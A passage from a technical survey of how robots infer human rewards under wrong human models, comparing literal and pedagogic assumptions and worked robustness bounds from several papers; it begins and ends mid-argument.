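- U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0.
- U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is a best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with that person.

In the delivery example, the four payoffs are 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.75.

The proof allows people to be irrational in any way, provided that teaching doesn't make things worse and that each robot has an exact model of the kind of person it assumes. It also covers deeper levels of reasoning about each other, such as a person teaching a robot that is built to expect teaching.

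A robot with the correct human model can still fail the best-response condition by using its belief badly. For example, a robot might guess whether the grass is fine by choosing each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. If the person is literal, this robot guesses right 67% of the time when it correctly treats them as literal, and 75% of the time when it wrongly treats them as pedagogic. The wrong model gives no such advantage to a robot that always picks the more probable answer.

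The ranking is also an average over the reward functions the person might have, so it can fail for a particular one. For example, when the grass is off limits, the pedagogic robot earns 1 with a literal person, while the literal robot earns 0.8 because it stops to ask.

### The safer assumption and the better one

Under this ranking, the literal robot is the maximin choice over these two people. By the last inequality, its lower payoff, U(H0, R0), is at least as high as the pedagogic robot's lower payoff, U(H0, R1).

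On average, either robot can do better, depending on how many people teach. If a share p of them are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot gains U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0) with each of these and loses U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1) with each of the others. The two robots break even when:

p × [U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)] = (1 − p) × [U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)]

With payoffs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, this is 0.1p = 0.3(1 − p), so p is 75%. The pedagogic robot does better on average only if more than three-quarters of people teach. Other payoffs that satisfy the ranking give quite different answers:

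| Payoffs, in the order of the ranking | Cost of treating a teacher as literal | Cost of treating a literal person as a teacher | Break-even share of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75 (the delivery) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |

In the last row, mistaking a teacher for a literal person is the worse error, so the pedagogic robot is the minimax-regret choice. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, although they summarize it as showing that misspecification is worse in one direction than the other. The theorem shows that a literal robot facing a teacher does at least as well in every game as a pedagogic robot facing a literal person. These robots face different people, and part of the literal robot's advantage is that a teacher is more helpful. The theorem therefore doesn't show which wrong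 assumption is worse when the person stays the same.

### How people teach

The theorem is useful to a designer only if real people resemble the two in the proof. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, recruited 60 people online to move a marker to a goal across a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles, and excluded two because of missing data. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. Half of the participants just collected points. The others also knew that another person would watch them and apply the lesson to a new grid, and that they would receive that person's winnings as a bonus.

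The people who just did the task took efficient routes. The teachers visited more of the safe colours and often looped back and forth between them. On average, the teachers revisited a tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others, though both groups won about as many points. A standard algorithm that assumes a literal person came closer to the true reward function when it learned from the teachers than from the others. This fits the middle inequality, in which a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one.

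Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal robot and a pedagogic robot. They took the human models from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal person in these models follows a Boltzmann formula at each step. The pedagogic person does the same, but with a modified reward:

r′ = r + κ × (the rise in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

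Here r is the reward for the step itself, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching. Ho and colleagues had picked the models' settings to make simulated routes look like people's routes, not to help a robot infer rewards.

Each robot guessed the most probable of the eight reward functions, and Milli and Dragan measured how often it was right. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. When both robots learned from teachers, the pedagogic robot should have done better, but it did slightly worse. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the literal assumption is better for teachers, only that a robot can gain nothing from assuming people are teaching, even when they are trying to.

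The pedagogic robot performed better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model, so the robot wasn't a best response to them and the first inequality didn't apply.

### Teachers who don't always teach

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people told to teach had just done the task, so they checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only collecting points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. When they simulated a group in which 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points, to 90%. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

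Another model assumed that each person switches between the two ways of acting from step to step. A half-and-half mixture fitted the teachers best as a group, and when every simulated person behaved that way, the pedagogic robot was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, accuracy fell to 90% again. Variation between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average amount of literal behaviour did.

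This accounts for only part of the failure. In simulation, the pedagogic robot beat the literal one even at 90%, so the break-even share of teachers there must have been below 70%. With real teachers it had no lead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the pedagogic model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot performs better under these departures. This finding is probably a better reason for a designer to choose the literal robot than the theorem is, since no real population consists of the two people in the proof. But the evidence comes from one small grid and one group of participants.

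Human observers handled the pedagogic assumption better than the robot did. Ho and colleagues showed the same demonstrations to new participants and told some of them that the person was trying to show which colours were safe (*Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020, gives a fuller account). Being told this multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, and watching a teacher multiplied them by 1.5. The benefit of the instruction did not differ significantly between observers who watched teachers and those who watched people just doing the task (p = 0.52). The instruction may simply have made people more attentive. The other observers heard nothing about the person's intentions, so some may have assumed teaching anyway.

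Ho and colleagues report the same general pattern for their computer models of literal and pedagogic observers, which seems to conflict with Milli and Dragan's result. Different scoring methods may explain some of this. Ho and colleagues averaged the probability that each model gave to the right answer, while Milli and Dragan counted correct guesses. An average probability can be higher for an overconfident observer than for one with the correct model, as in the example of the robot that guessed about the grass at random.

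A robot could also try to tell from the demonstration whether the person is teaching. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that was unsure about this, and it rated the teachers' routes as more deliberately informative than the others. Milli and Dragan tried a similar idea by giving the pedagogic robot the step-by-step mixture model. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than the purely pedagogic one, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve.

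Adapting to a partner may be easier when the robot can see the results. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), agents built on language models coordinated best when their depths of reasoning about each other were well matched, and an agent that adjusted its depth to its partner did better across several tasks. In the repeated games, these agents could see whether the previous round had worked, whereas a robot that only watches a demonstration doesn't find out whether it has understood the demonstration.

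### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how one model of a person can predict behaviour better than another but be worse for inferring goals. The example has two reward functions, A and B, and three possible behaviours, x, y and z. The robot's designer must choose between two models and has nine observations of people whose reward function is known.

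| Behaviour | Seen under A | Seen under B | Model 1: probability under A, B | Model 2: probability under A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 times | Never | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| y | Once | 2 times | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| z | Never | 4 times | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so no model could predict these data better. It gives the nine observations a joint probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times Model 2's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

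The robot now infers the reward function from behaviour, starting with equal probabilities for A and B. Under either model, x proves A and z proves B, so only the three observations of y affect the comparison. Under Model 1, y is equally likely given A or B, so the robot gives each a probability of 1/2. The joint probability it gives to the right answers in all three cases is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Under Model 2, y makes the robot 2/3 sure of B, which is correct in two of the three cases. The joint probability is then (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, which is higher than under Model 1. Milli and Dragan print the exponent on 2/3 as 3, which would reverse the comparison, but this is a slip, because only two people with reward function B chose y.

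Model 2 does better at inference because its error offsets an error in the robot's prior. The prior treats A and B as equally common, but B accounts for six of the nine observations. Model 2 exaggerates how often people with reward function B choose y, which pushes the robot towards B, as a correct prior would. If the prior is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, Model 1 scores 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 scores 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor is also better at inference.

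That mechanism can't explain why the pedagogic robot failed, because each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and the robot's uniform prior was therefore correct. But even with a correct prior, if both models of the human are wrong, the one that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring the reward. A model's predictive score depends partly on how well it predicts behaviour that is common whatever the person wants. A pedagogic model might score well by predicting that teachers linger on coloured tiles, and still lead the robot to draw the wrong conclusions about the colours from that lingering.

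### A robot that the person can't correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pedagogic robot on different grounds in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), showing that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to get what they want.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will place the third and the robot the fourth. The person wants either a wide shape or a tall one. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns the pair 1 point and each wrong block loses them 1.

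Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the wide shape. Suppose the person does want it and places a block at the side. A perfectly rational literal person would certainly do this for the wide shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one, so the literal robot's belief in "wide" becomes:

b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b / (1 + b)

The literal robot got the same kind of evidence from the pavement, and setting b to 1/2 gives the same 67%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the expression an inference ceiling. The calculation already assumes the person is perfectly rational, so raising β further can't increase the belief.

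The ceiling is below one half when 4b < 1 + b, that is, when b is less than one third. If b is 20%, the robot ends up only 33% sure of "wide" and puts its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have become certain of "tall" and put its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

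A pedagogic robot interprets the same move differently. A person who wants the tall shape and considers how a literal robot will react should put their block on top, because the robot will then be certain of the goal. A block at the side would leave the literal robot less certain and more likely to make a mistake. The pedagogic robot accounts for this, so it takes a block at the side to mean "wide" and adds another one there. The person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start.

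### Why both results hold

The block example satisfies Milli and Dragan's ranking. With b at 20%, and with people who don't make mistakes, the payoffs are:

| | Person wants wide | Person wants tall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot, pedagogic person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Literal robot, pedagogic person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal robot, literal person | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic robot, literal person | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

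A literal person who wants the tall shape puts their block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot then builds the wrong shape. Because 80% of people want the tall shape, this happens often enough that the pedagogic robot does worse with literal people on average. It breaks even when 50% of people are teachers.

Milli and Dragan fix how each person behaves and ask how well each robot does on average. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead ask what a person could achieve by choosing the right action. They say that a pedagogic robot responds more to a person's actions even if its model of the person is wrong. The example supports this, because a literal person who wants the wide shape gets it from the pedagogic robot but never from the literal one.

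The choice of robot also depends on what the worst case covers. Milli and Dragan's theorem takes the worst case over people but averages over what they want. If the worst case covers both, the pedagogic robot is the maximin choice here, because its lowest payoff is 1 and the literal robot's is 0. Minimax regret gives the same choice. A designer has reason to choose the literal robot if the main goal is good results from people who ignore the robot, and the pedagogic one if the bigger worry is a robot that starts out confident and wrong.

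The problem with the literal robot is less serious if the person has more chances to act. Each further piece of evidence as strong as a block at the side would double the odds of "wide", so the robot's belief would go from 20% to 33%, 50% and then 67%. A person who could speak to the robot or stop it wouldn't be stuck either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the solution is optimal only when every goal has its own signal and sending that signal carries no penalty. They leave for later work the cases where one action is the best signal for several goals.

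People would also have to reason very precisely. Someone who wants the tall shape has a reason to put their block on top only because a literal robot might make a mistake. If that robot chooses its own actions with a β of 1, the top is worth 0.44 points more to the person than the side, and a person with a β of 5 would choose it about 90% of the time. If the robot's β is 10, the advantage shrinks to about 0.0025 points, and the person would need a β of nearly 900 to choose the top as often. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive this exponential growth in the β a person needs. They calculated the robots' beliefs for a range of priors and values of β but didn't test the method on people. In Milli and Dragan's experiment, the pedagogic robot lost its advantage with real people.

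### When people don't choose their feedback deliberately

A robot can also go wrong by assuming that people deliberately choose how to give it feedback. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, where a person could correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better choice. A robot that took into account the person's choice between the two learned more about the lava than one that considered only the feedback itself. But if the person had just pressed the nearest button, the lack of a correction would not be evidence about the lava.

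Jeon and colleagues gave the choice between types of feedback its own rationality coefficient. They simulated people with different coefficients and robots that assumed coefficients from 0 to 10. When people picked the type of feedback at random, robots that assumed a deliberate choice ended up with badly distorted beliefs and high regret. When people's true coefficient was 2.5 or more, assuming the wrong coefficient changed the robot's belief very little.

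Assuming the correct value didn't always give the lowest regret. This may be because Jeon and colleagues averaged regret over all the reward functions in the robot's belief, as if the robot picked one at random to act on, instead of letting it choose the best plan for the belief as a whole. They advise designers to assume deliberate choice only for people who choose their type of feedback well.

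## How far a wrong human model can distort the inferred reward

Wrong choice sets, wrong values of β and mistaken ideas about teaching all lead a robot to mispredict what people do. Hong and colleagues cover all of these errors by asking whether a slightly wrong human model leads to only a slightly wrong inferred reward function. They prove that the inferred reward can be very wrong in contrived cases, but that under stated conditions its error is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, but most of the disagreement comes from the different premises of the two analyses.

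### Measuring how wrong a human model is

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real person:

D = the sum of p(c) × ln[p(c) / m(c)] over everything the person might do

Here p(c) is the probability that the person does c, and m(c) is the probability that the model assigns to c. D is zero when p and m are equal for every c, and it grows when the person often does things to which the model assigns a low probability.

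The coffee drinker, who wants the cup upright and has a β of 5, spills 75% of the coffee 78% of the time and all of it 22% of the time. If the robot assumes a β of 1, the divergence D is 0.10. If it has the right β but assumes that the person could follow all five trajectories, D is 3.8. If it assumes that the 75% spill was the only option, D is infinite, because the person sometimes does something the model rules out. Yet the robot that assumes only one option learns nothing, while the robot that assumes five trajectories becomes confident that the person likes spilling. A small D is a good sign, but of two wrong models, the one with the larger D can do less harm.

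For a task with many steps, Hong and colleagues calculate D separately in each situation. Their negative theorem limits the largest D over all situations and reward functions. Their positive theorem uses only the average D over the situations the person reaches, given their true reward function. These choices make both theorems stronger. In both, the robot picks the single reward function that makes the data most probable, instead of keeping a belief over several.

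### A tiny error that reverses the inference

Hong and colleagues prove the negative theorem for continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on D, however small, a person could stay within that limit and still have a reward function far from the one the robot infers.

In their example, slightly simplified, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward is the number itself for someone who likes high numbers, and 1 minus the number for someone who likes low ones. The robot assumes a β of 1 and sees the person pick a number within a millionth of 1, which it calculates is 2.7 times as likely from someone who likes high numbers. But suppose people who like low numbers are actually 1,000 times as likely to pick a number in that narrow band as the model predicts. A robot that knew this would put the odds at about 370 to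 1 in favour of the person liking low numbers. This difference in behaviour adds only about 0.003 to the divergence because the band is so narrow, and a band a thousandth as wide would add a thousandth as much.

Even with this habit, someone who likes low numbers lands in the band only about once in 1,700 choices. Hong and colleagues require every demonstrated action to be the person's single most likely one, but when actions are continuous, even the most likely one can be very rare. They acknowledge that the person in their proof has biases at exactly the actions in the data, and that such data may not represent the person's behavior.

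The theorem as printed also overstates the error. It puts the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters at more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidates. If the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the true parameter is at most 0.5 away, so the squared distance is at most 0.25. The argument supports a quarter of the largest squared distance, which is still large enough to make the inference useless.

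### A bound on the error

The positive theorem limits the average squared error in the reward parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is now the average divergence under the true reward function, and c measures how sharply the probability of the person's behaviour depends on the reward parameters. If D halves, so does the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues state this as an average over finite sets of demonstrations. In the last step of their proof, they drop a term because they treat it as a divergence, which can't be negative. The term isn't a divergence, because the data come from the true reward function, not the inferred one. With plenty of data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. Let S(θ) be the model's average surprise when the robot assumes reward parameters θ, which is the average of −ln m(c) over what the person does.

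1. With enough data, the robot picks the parameters θ̂ that make S smallest.
2. If S curves upwards by at least c in every direction, then moving from θ̂ to the true parameters θ* raises S by at least (c/2) × ‖θ̂ − θ*‖².
3. S(θ) equals the person's own unpredictability plus the divergence D(θ). The unpredictability is the same for every θ, so S(θ*) − S(θ̂) = D(θ*) − D(θ̂). This is at most D(θ*), because D(θ̂) can't be negative.
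4. Combining the last two steps gives ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D(θ*).

Hong and colleagues require more curvature than this. Under their condition, strong log-concavity, the logarithm of an action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount as a reward parameter rises. This must hold for every action in every situation, for both the real person and the model. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, further increases can't make it more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better.

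They also give a small counterexample on a three-by-three grid. Going up from the centre is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. This can happen whenever one action leads to two different prizes and one prize gains value as the other loses it.

The shorter argument needs only the average surprise to curve upwards, which is easier to satisfy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the average surprise never curves downwards under the maximum causal entropy model, a relative of the Boltzmann model, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The paper also shows that the average surprise over a finite set of demonstrations can curve downwards if actions have random results. Even when the average surprise never curves downwards, its curvature is zero in some direction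 if some change in the parameters has no effect on what the person does. Then c is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Trying the bound on the coffee cup

Suppose the reward is −w times the fraction spilled, so w = 1 means "keep upright" and w = −1 means "spill". The robot considers every w from −5 to 5 and has unlimited demonstrations from the coffee drinker, whose true w is 1.

| The robot's mistake | Divergence | Inferred w | Squared error | Bound on squared error | What the robot does |
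|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes β is 1 instead of 5 | 0.10 | 5 | 16 | 18.7 | Spills nothing |
| Assumes all five trajectories were possible | 3.8 | −0.6 | 2.6 | About 2,500 | Spills everything |

With the wrong β, the bound is close to the actual error, but the error does no harm because the robot still carries the cup level, even though it overestimates how much the person cares by a factor of five. With the wrong choice set, the error is much smaller, but the inferred weight has the wrong sign. The bound is useless in this second case because no two candidates have a squared distance greater than 100.

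The bound applies to the reward's parameters, but a designer cares about what the robot does. Hong and colleagues suggest that future work use a distance measure that better reflects how similar two reward functions are.

### From a person's bias to a divergence

A designer rarely knows the divergence but may have some idea of how biased people are. Hong and colleagues therefore prove two further bounds for a person who plans by the standard model but has one false belief or habit. The discount factor γ says how much the person values the future, with a reward t steps away counting γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If the person is wrong about what their actions do, the bound is:

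D ≤ 2 × A × R × Δ / (1 − γ)²

A is the number of actions, R is the largest reward in a single step, and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities of an action's outcomes. Someone who slips 30% of the time but thinks it is 29.5% has a Δ of 0.01.

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.99, that small mistake gives a bound of 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 800. This bound is no help, because the divergence can't exceed about 201 whatever the person believes. Under these settings, one action can't be worth over 200 more than another, so the standard model never gives any action a probability below about exp(−201). To bring the bound down to 0.1, Δ would have to be about one in a million. With a γ of 0.9, the original mistake gives a bound of 8.

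For a short-sighted person, whose γ is lower than the robot assumes, the bound is:

D ≤ 2 × A × R × (difference in γ) / [(1 − robot's γ) × (1 − person's γ)]

If the robot assumes 0.99 and the person has 0.98, this comes to 400, which is also more than is possible. In both formulas, the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but neither is very informative about biases of a realistic size in tasks with a long horizon. Evidence about those cases has to come from experiments.

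### What happened in simulation and with people

Hong and colleagues first used three simulated grids, each eight squares by four. A simulated person could head for a distant goal past patches of lava or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. They moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The goal was worth 3, but the robot had to infer that value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint.

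In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. The same mistake about slipping distorted the inferred reward most in the grid where it changed the person's behaviour most.

The other test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged how much sideways acceleration their engines gave or hadn't finished learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

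Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The researchers trained a program to copy the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. They started the robot with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the copy. As the mixture approached the copy, the error in the inferred pad position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

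This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The divergence was bound to fall, because mixing more of the true behaviour into a model can't move the model further from that behaviour. Real improvements in human models aren't made this way, and they might fix one bias while leaving another that used to offset it. Pooling ten people also hides individual habits. In every experiment the robot had to infer only one number, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong than a reward with many features. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that treating short-sighted people as nearly rational could be worse than ignoring them.

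### What each human model tolerates

Skalse and Abate set a stricter test. They assume the robot has seen enough to know exactly how the person behaves in one environment, and that it may settle on any reward function that explains this behaviour under its human model. The model passes for a given kind of person only if every such reward function is close to the true one, whatever the person wants. The model must also be able to explain everything this kind of person might do, and the reward functions inferred with it must be close to the true one when the model is correct.

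The metric compares two reward functions by how they rank plans. It first removes anything that doesn't affect the ranking, such as 10 added to every option in a single choice. It then scales what is left of each function to a length of 1 and takes half the distance between the two results. The final distance is 0 if the functions rank all plans identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the coffee example, the error is 0 for the robot with the wrong β and 1 for the robot with the wrong choice set, which matches what each robot does to the coffee. A small distance also limits how much reward the robot can lose in that environment, as a share of the gap between the best plan and the worst.

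In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate worked out what three standard human models tolerate if the robot has to get the whole ranking right:

| Human model | The person it assumes | Errors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann | Favours better actions, judging each as if they would act perfectly afterwards | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably | A wrong weight on the bonus |

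Even when the optimal model is correct, the robot can't use it to fully determine the reward from behaviour. Two perfectly rational people with the same favourite among three options behave identically, although one may hate the option that the other ranks second. With the Boltzmann model, the robot can make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. It couldn't do this in the earlier example of tilting and flipping a cup, because it had only two reward functions to choose from.

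The Boltzmann model still works under a wider range of errors about the person if the robot only has to find the best plan for the same environment. The requirement is then that the person takes every action occasionally and the best one most often. People who follow the maximum causal entropy model can fail this requirement, because they may favour an action that leads to many decent options over the one that leads to the best option.

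In their later analysis, Skalse and Abate allow a small error in the ranking. With the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, the error stays within this limit if and only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. A designer can't easily check this condition, because doing so requires knowing how people behave for every reward function they might have.

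### Why small departures can reverse the ranking

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a model still leads to approximately the right reward for every person who behaves almost as it predicts. They prove that it does only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour. This condition fails for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

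The problem arises with people who hardly care how large the spill is. A coffee drinker whose w is 0.01 chooses the smaller spill 50.3% of the time, while one whose w is −0.01 chooses it 49.7% of the time. The two want opposite things, but a quirk that shifts their behaviour by one percentage point can make either look like the other.

A reward function can contain large numbers even when the part that affects choices is tiny, so excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't help. For example, someone might get 10 points whatever happens to the cup and another 0.01 for keeping it upright. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the size of the part that affects choices. If w must be either 1 or −1, the person chooses the smaller spill 78% or 22% of the time, respectively, and a quirk would have to shift their behaviour by 28 percentage points before the robot got the sign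 wrong. This restriction is reasonable if the person clearly cares about the task, but some features may matter to them much less than others, and the robot can still infer the wrong sign for those.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

Most surprisingly, Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to even the slightest error in the discount factor or in the dynamics (what each action leads to).

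Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop at a shop on the way. Their discount factor γ is 0.98, but the robot assumes 0.99 and uses it to plan. Under one candidate reward function, going straight earns 0 and entering the shop earns 1. Under another, entering the shop earns 981 and leaving it earns −1,000. The person values the stop at 1 under both functions (981 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 1 under the second), so they behave the same way whichever is true. The robot values the stop at 1 under the first function but at 981 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −9 under the second. It should therefore stop under the first and go straight under the second, but it can't tell from the person's behaviour which function is right.

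With the correct discount factor, the robot still couldn't tell these reward functions apart, but it wouldn't need to, because they would recommend the same plans. With a smaller error in γ, the same reversal requires larger rewards and penalties that nearly cancel out. If two possible true reward functions rank plans in almost opposite orders and the robot infers the same reward function from both, its answer must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them, which is the size of error the theorem guarantees. By Skalse and Abate's formula, nearly unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart, not 0.5 as they describe, so an error of 0.5 is somewhat less bad than that but still very large.

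Errors about the dynamics can have a similar effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, the floor is slippery for the person, so a step to the right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching values for moves to the left, the two functions produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. But a robot that never slips should always go right under the first function and always go left under the second.

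Skalse and Abate note that researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. A designer can test whether this uncertainty matters by fitting the reward with several plausible discount factors and checking whether the robot's plans change.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues' bounds shrink to zero as the error in γ or the dynamics does. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error of either kind can be disastrous. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions:

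| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions with identical behaviour | Excluded by assumption | Allowed |
| Effect of the reward on behaviour | At least a fixed strength (c) | Can be arbitrarily weak |
| Size of rewards | Limited, and the limit enters the bounds | Unlimited |
| Error in the reward | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how plans are ranked |
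| Reward functions covered | The true one | Every one the person might have |

The first two rows matter most. In the shop example, the robot can raise the payment for entering and the charge for leaving together without changing any prediction about the person. The average surprise is therefore flat in that direction, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound is infinite. Their theorem doesn't apply to the example, so the two don't conflict.

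Limiting the size of rewards isn't enough. If we divide every number in the shop example by 1,000, no reward is larger than 1, but the two functions still rank the stop differently. The person now prefers it by only 0.001, so they are one of the people who hardly care. Skalse and Abate's metric ignores the overall size of rewards and counts this as a full reversal, whereas in Hong and colleagues' bounds on the divergence, the error remains small.

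Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data determine a unique reward function, which is usually false, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. The criticism is fair, but the restriction can be realistic. When a designer describes a task with a few features, such as the angle of the cup and its distance from a laptop, the reward function usually can't contain large rewards and penalties that cancel out, though a flexible one with a separate value for every possible movement easily can. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the candidates still include the true reward function.

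Designers could instead try to make the human model more accurate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to do this, including models of people who take risk into account or who don't discount by a fixed γ. Other researchers have tried to learn the human model from data, which Shah and colleagues found difficult in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a robot can't reliably learn both the human model and the reward function from the same behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation. Degenerate explanations, such as that the person wants exactly whatever they do, are always available and about as simple as the truth.

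### Recent bounds with a term for the wrong model

Bounds published in 2026 separate the error that more data can remove from the error that it can't. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a robot that fits a weighted sum of features to n demonstrations. With high probability, and once n is large enough, they show that:

divergence of the fitted model ≤ divergence of the best-fitting model + a term that shrinks as 1/n

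This rate is much faster than the 1/√n of earlier results. If the human model is right, the best-fitting model has no divergence and the inferred weights approach the true ones. If the human model is wrong, the inferred weights approach those of the best-fitting model just as fast, and the theorem doesn't limit how far these are from the true weights. For the robot that assumes all five coffee trajectories, the inferred w approaches −0.6, which has a divergence of 0.67, while the true w of 1 has a divergence of 3.8.

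*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a bound on the quality of the robot's plans, which is closer to what a designer wants. The robot asks for demonstrations in several environments with different dynamics, then plans in any of them. Leaving out constants, the paper's bound for an imperfect person is:

robot's loss ≤ a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate + the person's own loss

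Both losses are relative to the best plan under the true reward function, and the person's loss is taken from the environment where it is largest. The robot therefore ends up doing about as well as the person who taught it, and the last term remains however many demonstrations the person gives. In an environment where the person could not give demonstrations, parts of the reward that the demonstrations never revealed can cause further error.

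If the person differs from the robot's model only in β, their loss is at most a constant times (true β / assumed β − 1)². A 10% error in β therefore causes a loss of at most 1% of that constant. A wrong β doesn't change how the reward function ranks plans, but it still causes a loss because the paper's measure of performance includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a person with a different β balances that bonus against the reward differently.

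Reward bias can also shrink smoothly as a robot's model of the world improves. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a robot that learns from people's preferences but can't see everything around it, and must estimate the rest using an imperfect model of how its surroundings change. The resulting bias in the reward falls with the square root of the average error in these estimates, so cutting the bias to a tenth requires cutting the error to a hundredth. Like Hong and colleagues' theorem, the proof assumes features of limited size and a minimum amount of curvature. It has no term for people who depart from the human model.

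The bound for imperfect demonstrators in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also relies on a strong assumption, that a single reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment. This is much like the condition under which Skalse and Abate's models tolerate an error. It fits someone who slightly misunderstands the task, but not a short-sighted person, who may seem to want different things depending on how far away the rewards are. It also excludes the coffee drinker if the robot assumes they can choose any of the five trajectories, because no value of w makes that model predict someone who never spills less than 75%.

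## Acting cautiously when the inferred reward may be wrong

A robot can limit the damage from a wrong guess about what a person wants by planning cautiously. This works only if the robot still considers the true reward function possible, and a wrong model of the human can lead it to rule that function out.

### Planning around lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design for the designer who tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists. The designer has written a reward function, but the robot treats it as evidence about the goal instead of as the goal itself. The human model is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour on the map they tested. If the true reward function is w, the probability that the designer writes a particular reward function is proportional to:

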